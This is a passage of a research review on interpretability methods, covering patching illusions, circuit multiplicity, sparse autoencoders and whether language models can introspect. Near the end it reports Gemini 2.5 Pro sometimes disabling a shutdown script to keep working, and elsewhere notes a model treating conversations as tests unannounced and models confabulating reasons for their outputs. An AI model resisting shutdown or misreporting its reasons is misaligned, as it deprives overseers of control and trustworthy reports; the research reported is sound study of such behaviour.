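The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and are identical in h₂. A patch along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes adds 2 to each. The 2 added to h₂ produces exactly the output one would expect if that direction stored x. A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell the last row of the table from the one above it.

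Makelov and colleagues found what seems to be the same thing when GPT-2 small had to choose the indirect object's name. They searched one MLP layer and found a direction that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, but patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all. Removing the part of a direction that cannot affect the output should make no difference if the direction is genuine, but here the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the running total to which every layer adds its results, and this one passed the check. Patching it reduced the preference by 141%, which reverses it, and by 128% after the same removal. The earlier analysis of this circuit had given them reason to expect the information there.

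This finding may also explain why researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it. The edit might work by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the check to h₃ in the tiny network, the one value that plainly carries the number, and h₃ failed too. After the removal, patching from the run on 5 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, because part of the h₃ direction lies along a combination of h₂ and h₃ that cancels out. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, since patching the MLP direction changed which name the model gave the higher probability in only 4.2% of cases.

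Wu and colleagues seem right that the check can't settle the matter alone. But the patch of the whole layer is separate evidence, and it is harder for them to explain. If the direction affected the output in ordinary runs, replacing everything in the layer should also have had some effect, unless something else in the layer cancelled it out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

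A more flexible search makes the problem worse. Researchers usually allow only linear pairings between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction one can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that the activations at each layer can lead to any of the outputs. Roughly, if the activations preserve the whole input, a complicated enough pairing can run the algorithm itself and then pick activations that make the network give the required answer.

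Sutter and colleagues did this even with language models that had random weights and could not identify indirect objects. They matched these models to an algorithm that identifies indirect objects, and the match scored 100% on the swap test. A perfect score can therefore result from the pairing alone, without showing that the model uses the algorithm.

Two further results from Sutter and colleagues suggest ways to detect such a match. The match broke down on sentences with names they had not used to fit the pairing. When they allowed only linear pairings, the score was low for an untrained model and rose roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear pairings look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Other researchers have evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search could miss these.

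### Features that depend on a setting

Explanations in terms of features have a similar problem, because researchers have to train the features before they can look for causes among them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a set of artificial units trained to reproduce a layer's activations with only a few units active at a time. The researchers choose the number of units, called the dictionary size.

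*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Larger dictionaries contained some features that smaller ones lacked, such as one for the phrase "make sure". They also combined features that smaller dictionaries kept separate. The paper illustrates this combining with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one needs to be active. Training favours the nine because it penalises active features.

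In a dictionary of 49,152 units, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into more general features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Two analysts who differed only in the number of units they chose might therefore give different causes for a model's next word, one citing an Einstein feature and the other a set of features for science, fame and Germany. Leask and colleagues recommend picking the dictionary size that suits the task.

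These two reports need not conflict, since "blue square" and "blue" plus "square" can be the same fact at different levels of detail. The missing features are a more serious problem, because an analyst with a small dictionary can leave out a real cause that no unit stands for. The analyst could not tell from the resulting explanation that anything was missing.

### Two analysts and the same model

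Disagreements between analysts could soon have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Circuits are an obvious way to describe that logic, though the quoted words don't mention them. Mahale (2026) therefore asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts who used the same tool on the same model, with different but defensible settings, would file compatible statements.

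Mahale also used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven analysis choices, including how to disable a component, how to corrupt the prompts, how to score the result, and how strict a threshold to use in selecting a circuit. Every option came from published code. One option always crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. A circuit met the threshold in 7,561 of them. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

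The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements. If n_c of the N combinations give statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1).

It came to 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour was due to the early layers and was widely distributed. The next most common, from 28%, was that it was due to the late layers and was sparse. Mahale's standard for filing a statement would require at least 80% of the combinations to agree on it, even at the most lenient level considered.

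The circuits had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections that belonged to at least one circuit belonged to both. This is still more than the about 0.3% expected by chance for circuits of the median size.

The overall flip rate overstates how much the analysts would disagree about location, because the statements partly describe circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That average includes the largest circuits, which all led to the same statement. With size left in the statements, the flip rate among circuits of equal size was between 34% and 58% for each size up to 2,000 connections. Agreeing on how to score circuits, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the overall rate only to 59.4%.

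Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits:

| | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |

When circuits of the same size are compared, the discovered ones are clearly more consistent than random ones, so the discovery methods do find something. The methods look worse than picking connections at random in the top row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model. It therefore always leads to the same statement, which makes random circuits look stable.

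Mahale tested only one task on one model, GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. A repeat on a second model had a registered plan but no results when the paper appeared. The sample of surviving circuits was also uneven, with just over half coming from one of the four scoring methods. An expert might reject some of the settings as poor choices, even though each has appeared in published code. But a regulator would need an agreed basis for rejecting them, which does not currently exist.

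### How much of a group of neurons matters

In many demonstrations, a researcher changes a chosen group of neurons rather than a whole circuit, and shows that the model's answer changes, while changing a random group has no such effect. In one by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons made a large model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how much of such a group is needed, using smaller models and different neurons.

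Three models with one to two billion weights answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer this, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then preferred "Simba", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

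A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to reverse the preference, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common, each of which reversed the preference on its own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data, so this difference is only suggestive.

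If neurons' effects simply add, separate subsets could each be enough to reverse a model's preference without being separate mechanisms. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by 2.5 points and each of 12 neurons can take away 0.5. Any six will reverse the preference, so the group splits into two halves that are each enough, even though all 12 neurons do the same thing. If the model had preferred "Scar" by 4 points, reversing the preference would take nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz found this pattern, and the neurons' effects were roughly additive.

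An experiment by Yavuz raises further doubt about such demonstrations. It identified 12 neurons in another small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model evidently needed something from these neurons to answer, but there was no sign that it concerned any particular city. The usual control, a comparison with random neurons, could not have revealed this.

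### Whether the rival explanations are really rivals

Defenders of internal explanations can reply that many of these rivals are one mechanism described in two ways. We can describe a unit as computing "both inputs are 1", or as computing "not both" with high and low values exchanged, and no experiment could decide between these descriptions because they are equivalent. With this in mind, Méloux and colleagues left such relabellings out of their counts. They also mention that physicists can formulate classical mechanics in two ways, with different basic quantities and identical predictions.

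According to Mahale, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that larger circuits with different components can carry out the same computation. Mahale replies that the 7,561 circuits were not interchangeable. When two of them ran on the same examples, they agreed about as often as their accuracy alone would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). This counts against treating them as one mechanism, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 contains many. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small got about half of the examples right, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. These small circuits may disagree because they are fragments that can't do the task.

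Another reply is that several mechanisms can coexist. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to add numbers along two routes at once, and GPT-2 has spare heads that copy the name when others fail. Yavuz cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found different faithful circuits for one task in large language models, including one circuit in which no single connection was indispensable. Wu and colleagues likewise interpret the tiny network as copying x in two ways at once, much as x − x + x equals x. If this is right, two different circuits found for the same task may both be real. But coexistence can't explain all the rival explanations, because the XOR network had only six hidden units, too few to run 45,543 separate mechanisms.

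The strongest reply is to drop the claim that the intervention found the only mechanism and keep the claim about its effect. None of the results above rules out that patching a direction changes the answers on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues hold that an intervention supports this claim and no more, and that identifying a class of explanations can be useful without knowing which one is true. An edit that works may be enough for someone who wants to reduce false refusals.

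That is a good defence of interventions as a means of control, but a causal explanation of something the model did has to apply to the run in which nobody intervened. In the tiny network, setting h₂ to 2 changes the output, but h₂ is 0 on every ordinary run, so it can't explain why the network outputs 5 for one input and 1 for another. The modest claim about the effect therefore holds in all these cases, but in some of them it doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did.

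### Evidence that would narrow the candidates

The most direct way to choose between two explanations is to find an intervention for which they predict different results, such as the swap into (1, 1) for the two XOR circuits. This requires researchers to state at least one serious rival explanation before they run the experiment. Repeating a successful intervention on similar prompts does little to narrow the choice, because all the surviving explanations already predict that it will succeed.

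Other checks follow from the ways in which the explanations above went wrong.

| Doubt | Check |
|---|---|
| The direction works through a path that the model doesn't normally use | Patch the whole component first, and see whether it has any effect |
| The pairing between algorithm and network does the work | Test it on names or subjects that played no part in fitting it, and on an untrained network |
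| The neurons matter to every question equally | Replace their activations with those from other questions of the same kind |
| The result depends on the analyst's settings | Repeat the analysis with other defensible settings, comparing circuits of equal size |

Méloux and colleagues would also require researchers to justify what they leave out. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own might still omit parts of the network that contribute in ordinary use. An explanation that also accounts for those parts has fewer rivals, because more findings could contradict it.

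Researchers could also merge candidates that turn out to be equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two models use the same method without first identifying the method. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter to the task. If the two models use the same method, one model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

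The test was first tried on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks came from six solutions written by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that used different kinds of solution scored 0.01 on average when compared, while the sorting networks scored 0.43 when compared with each other. The test also separated GPT-2 from the Pythia models on the indirect object task, which agrees with what other researchers had concluded from the models' circuits.

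Tests like this one, on networks with a known solution, meet Jonas and Kording's demand that researchers try their methods on systems they already understand. The result for GPT-2 and Pythia is less secure, because making the variants required knowing which components don't matter, and Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits. If those circuits depend on the analyst's settings as much as Mahale's did, the test's result depends on those settings too.

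For the balloon refusal, the obvious candidates are Joad and colleagues' eleven directions. Steering along any of them has much the same effect, so more steering won't separate them. A better experiment would patch each direction in turn with ordinary activations from "How do I fill up a balloon?" and check which patches turn the apology into instructions. If only one did, that direction would be the best candidate for what the words "blow up" had changed. If several did, the next step would be to remove the part those directions share and test whether the patches still worked.

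## Whether a model can report its own internal operations

If a model could report which of its activations made it refuse a request, researchers would need to run fewer experiments on its activations. To report this reliably, the model would need privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer of the same behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your expression or what you tell them.

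A model can say true things about itself without privileged access. After refusing the balloon question, it might say that it tends to be careful with requests that sound violent. A researcher who had read the transcript could say the same, so the model's statement would add nothing useful. Experiments on self-reports therefore either compare the model with an outside observer or change something inside it and check whether its report changes too.

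### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something that it doesn't |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been different too | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its training taught it to |
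| Internality | The state affects the description from inside the model, without going through text the model has already written | A model infers from its own strange earlier replies that someone has tampered with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state before it describes the state | A model starts a sentence with "I am thinking about", and an artificial push towards the word "love" completes it |

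Grounding applies the interventionist test for causes to the report itself. The last condition is the hardest to check, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested several Claude models by adding a known concept to their activations and asking them about it:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and save its activation just before it replies.
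2. Subtract its average activation for other words. The result is a vector v that stands for the concept.
3. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and answers, add a multiple of v to its activations at one layer. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Have a second model judge the answer.

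A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without this last requirement, the model could have succeeded by inferring the concept from its own words. For example, when "amphitheaters" was injected at a late layer, the model in one response first denied any injected thought, then used the word in mid-sentence and changed its answer.

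Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought. Weak injections often went unreported, and strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean". The model said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the injection had affected its words without affecting its answer to the question.

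The vectors might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed a detection because this allowed it to mention the concept. Lindsey therefore let the model talk about any concept after saying no, and the success rate was still 18% over 50 trials. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers later found the effect even when they removed the injected vector before asking for the report.

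These controls make it likely that some of the reports depended on the injected state. The ability seems narrow, though. The 20% comes from the most favourable layer and strength, and the prompt told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another approach tests whether a model can predict its own answers better than a different model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as what the second character of their response to a prompt would be, without letting them write out the response first. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of correct answers about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly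 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o, the more capable model, more training examples did not close the gap. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without giving it any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This suggests it was doing more than repeating stored facts about itself.

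Binder and colleagues think the models may predict their answers by self-simulation. Given a sentence about the summit of Mount …, the model would internally generate "Fuji" and then output its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story. A model that simulates itself could contribute to a causal explanation by predicting whether it would have answered the balloon question if the user had written "inflate", but a researcher can find that out by changing the word and running the model.

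The advantage also disappeared on a question that matters more for explaining behaviour, which was whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Binder and colleagues found that Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### When an outsider does as well

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better merely because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to rule this out with 21 models, some of them nearly identical. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

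- ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), which compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.
- ΔMeta is the corresponding preference when the model has to say which sentence is better English.

If a model has privileged access to its own internal operations, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a copy trained from a different random start. The correlations were weak, never above 0.25. The result was the same on a simpler task, choosing the likelier next word.

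Song and colleagues made a stricter comparison than Binder and colleagues did. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because the models Song and colleagues tested hadn't been trained to predict themselves. The most direct test would be to train near-identical models to predict each other, which neither team did.

Another negative result concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a program's choice among likely tokens is. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. As Aoki and colleagues describe, Song and co-authors then asked a model for a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature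 just as well.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar problem in experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who had labelled sentences according to a model's activations. After being shown some of the labelled sentences, the model could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched its accuracy with a classifier that saw only the numbers assigned to the words before the first layer. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

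### Detecting that something is unusual

Concept injection avoids this problem, since an outsider can't find the injected vector in the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept that, but question what the model detects. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its activations.

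Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injected trials from ordinary ones, much as Claude had, but they often called the gaslight trials injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulation through the prompt" as a third answer, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of manipulation. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better, because outsiders cannot access those models' activations.

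Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states. They would not call it introspection if a simple program printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, even if the program were nearly always right.

This requirement matters less for causal explanation than for whether models introspect, because a dependable alarm of this kind would still give researchers true information about the model's activations. The gaslight result is a bigger problem for causal explanation. If a model gives the same report whether someone has edited its activations or its prompt, researchers can't use that report to determine which of the two caused its behaviour.

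### The components behind correct reports

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how an injected vector leads to a report. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept vector at one of these tokens or at none, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not use anything it had already written.

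| Model | Named the right token (chance is 10%) | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are favourable because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. But random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. Accuracy was also low when they wrote the concept's name into the prompt instead of injecting it. This partly answers the worry about unusual prompts, although the test differed from the gaslight trials.

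Using activation patching, Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads. Gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports an injection. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even if the rest of the run contained an injection. One or two router heads in a later layer help select which token the model names. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router heads' token in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3–5%.

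A model's report of its internal state can fail at more than one stage. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that a real picture in the prompt suppressed correct reports of an injected concept. Replacing the picture's activations with those of a plain grey image by layer 15 restored the reports. When the replacement came later, correct reports stayed rare, and the model often described the concept as something visible in the picture. In those cases, the injected state still caused the report, but the model misidentified the concept's source.

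### Reporting trained preferences

An injected concept is an odd thing to report, because it plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to a reason. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented customers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each customer had five hidden preferences, and the value of an item was

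U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is a feature such as noise or price, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is a weight chosen at random. The model saw only examples of choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature.

The model learned to make good choices long before it could accurately report how it made them. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Some smaller models chose about as well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did.

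Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense, nor could it have read them off its earlier choices, which were in other conversations. It might still have learned a separate fact about each customer and recited that. To test for this, Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of the newly trained parameters that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

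This is good evidence that, in models that report accurately, choosing and reporting partly depend on the same thing. The evidence comes from 32 pairs of models, and the two groups' scores overlap, so the measure can't be used to certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right weights through some unrelated process.

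### Models trained to describe activations

Researchers can also train a second model to report on the first. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the original model, trained to answer questions about the original's activations. Researchers insert those activations at reserved places in the copy's prompt, and the copy answers in ordinary language.

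Such copies can describe a model's activations better than other models can, and some researchers take this to show that models have privileged access to themselves. Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage comes from the architecture, because a copy already computes with the same kinds of activation, while a different model must first learn to translate them. This seems right, and it means that the oracle's usefulness depends on whether its descriptions are correct, not on whether anything introspects. The answers themselves are little help in judging their correctness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's sentences don't indicate how certain they are, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

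The training of a natural language autoencoder includes a check on its descriptions of a model's activations. A verbaliser model turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor model turns that text back into an activation. Researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that, in very large models, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. But the descriptions also include false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training does not make these less frequent. The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and a false detail can help if it produces nearly the same activation as the true detail would.

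Other checks compare the description with the text that produced the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests how well questions can be answered from the description alone, and separately checks each claim in the description against the text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues have one model reconstruct the original text from the activation and a second model, which they do not train, answer questions about the reconstruction. A reader can then inspect the reconstructed text. Descriptions from different methods can also be compared with each other. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle and an autoencoder shared only a minority of concepts in their descriptions of the same activations.

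These checks work best for facts that are in the text. Researchers have used autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without saying so, and the text of the conversation could not confirm a description of that kind. Even when a description is correct, researchers still have to test whether the content affected the behaviour, as they do with a probe. For example, if the description of the balloon run includes a representation of explosives, a researcher could change that representation and see whether the model answers.

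### Why a grounded report can still give the wrong reason

Three kinds of self-report have changed when researchers changed the state being reported: some reports of an injected concept, reports of where a vector was injected, and some models' reports of trained preferences. Judgements of grammar and reports of sampling temperature have no comparable support. In these three cases, the researchers had chosen the state and could check the report against it, but nobody knows the right answer when a user asks a model why it refused.

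A model can also report a real state that didn't cause its behaviour. Earlier work found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a researcher could make a model refuse the balloon question by pushing its activations along either one. The researcher could then ask the model why it refused. If its answers depend on the cause, they should differ between the two cases. If both answers are that the request seemed dangerous, they aren't evidence of what caused the refusal, even if the model can reliably detect injected concepts.

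When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the usual human method of carrying the one rather than the two computational paths they had found inside it.

In a later experiment, Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say that the word was intentional. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect, so the model's claim about its intention depended on its earlier activations. But in the same reply, the model made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, when the actual cause was the injection.

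## What reliance on such explanations costs researchers

Researchers who rely on a wrong explanation of a model's behaviour may publish an unsupported claim, edit the wrong part of the model, or trust a model they shouldn't. Even a correct explanation may take far more work than a simpler method. But researchers who do without internal explanations must rely on behavioural tests, which fail in other ways.

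### Causal claims with unstated assumptions

An experiment supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether researchers state such assumptions, as economists are expected to when they claim a causal effect.

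Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder recorded what kind of claim each abstract made, whether the text stated its assumptions, and whether the researchers had run a test that could have refuted the claim. The coder also noted whether the researchers had offered a good score, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces, in place of stated assumptions. Lin and Liu object that "validation is not identification". A high score shows that an explanation fits, but a rival explanation might fit just as well.

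Two coders then applied the same rules to 30 papers, using only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue.

| Finding | 10 papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| A section stating the assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| A causal claim that the abstract only implies | 8 | 18 to 22 |
| A score in place of stated assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26, depending on how disagreements were settled |

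Six of the ten papers partly discussed their assumptions. None contained what the coder counted as a full test that could refute the claim.

The zero for the 30 papers means little, because someone who reads only an abstract could hardly find a section in the main text. The zero for the ten papers is better evidence, though Lin and Liu picked those papers deliberately and don't offer the figure as an estimate for the whole field. The two coders also agreed only weakly about whether researchers had disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that researchers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may have been unclear too.

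Some of the audit's coding seems harsh, since researchers can test an assumption without giving it its own section. The audit records no test that could have refuted the work on the indirect object circuit, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported finding some.

Early work on sparse autoencoders assumed that they recover the model's own basic features. But Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder's dictionary were missing from a smaller one's. Lin and Liu argue that because nobody had stated the assumption, readers had no warning of which conclusions depended on it.

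Published criticism of a method may discourage researchers from using a score in place of assumptions. Under the stricter rule for settling disagreements, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to the literature on how patching can mislead, though the groups are too small to be sure.

### Work that a simpler method would have done

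*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared internal methods with simpler ones on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One task was to detect whether a passage contained a concept. The other was steering, or getting the model to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scored 1.5, and a zero on any rating made the overall score zero.

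| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with features chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
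| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Word counts, which require no access to the model, detected concepts nearly as well as the best internal methods. The writing habits of the AI that produced the passages made this easier. The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but gave almost no control over it, which shows the gap between association and intervention.

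Part of the autoencoders' poor result came from bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. With the new labels, steering came close to LoRA on several forums, though it still did worse than prompting. They kept only the best-matching features, so the result doesn't show that an autoencoder will have a usable feature for every concept.

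Neither comparison shows that internal explanations are false. Developers train models to follow prompts, so prompting should be better at controlling them, but it doesn't explain how the model carries out the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label is right. Someone who only wants the model to mention a bridge can prompt it, and has no reason to train an autoencoder.

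### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, announced in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It also found that most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models, long written reasoning and agents acting in complicated settings.

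The team had measured its progress on autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how accurate the reconstructions needed to be. The researchers learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

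They now recommend choosing a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The instructions said it would be shut down if it requested the next problem, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

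This is a good causal explanation by the interventionist standard, and it required no access to activations. But it supports the claim about the prompt better than the claim about confusion. A model that preferred to keep working unless given a firm order might also have complied with one. Researchers could distinguish confusion from such a preference by resolving the conflict without giving an order, for example by telling the model that the remaining problems no longer needed solving.

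*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal the team gave up. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but someone who doesn't know why it works can't tell when it will fail. Gao also thinks understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems that differ from current ones.

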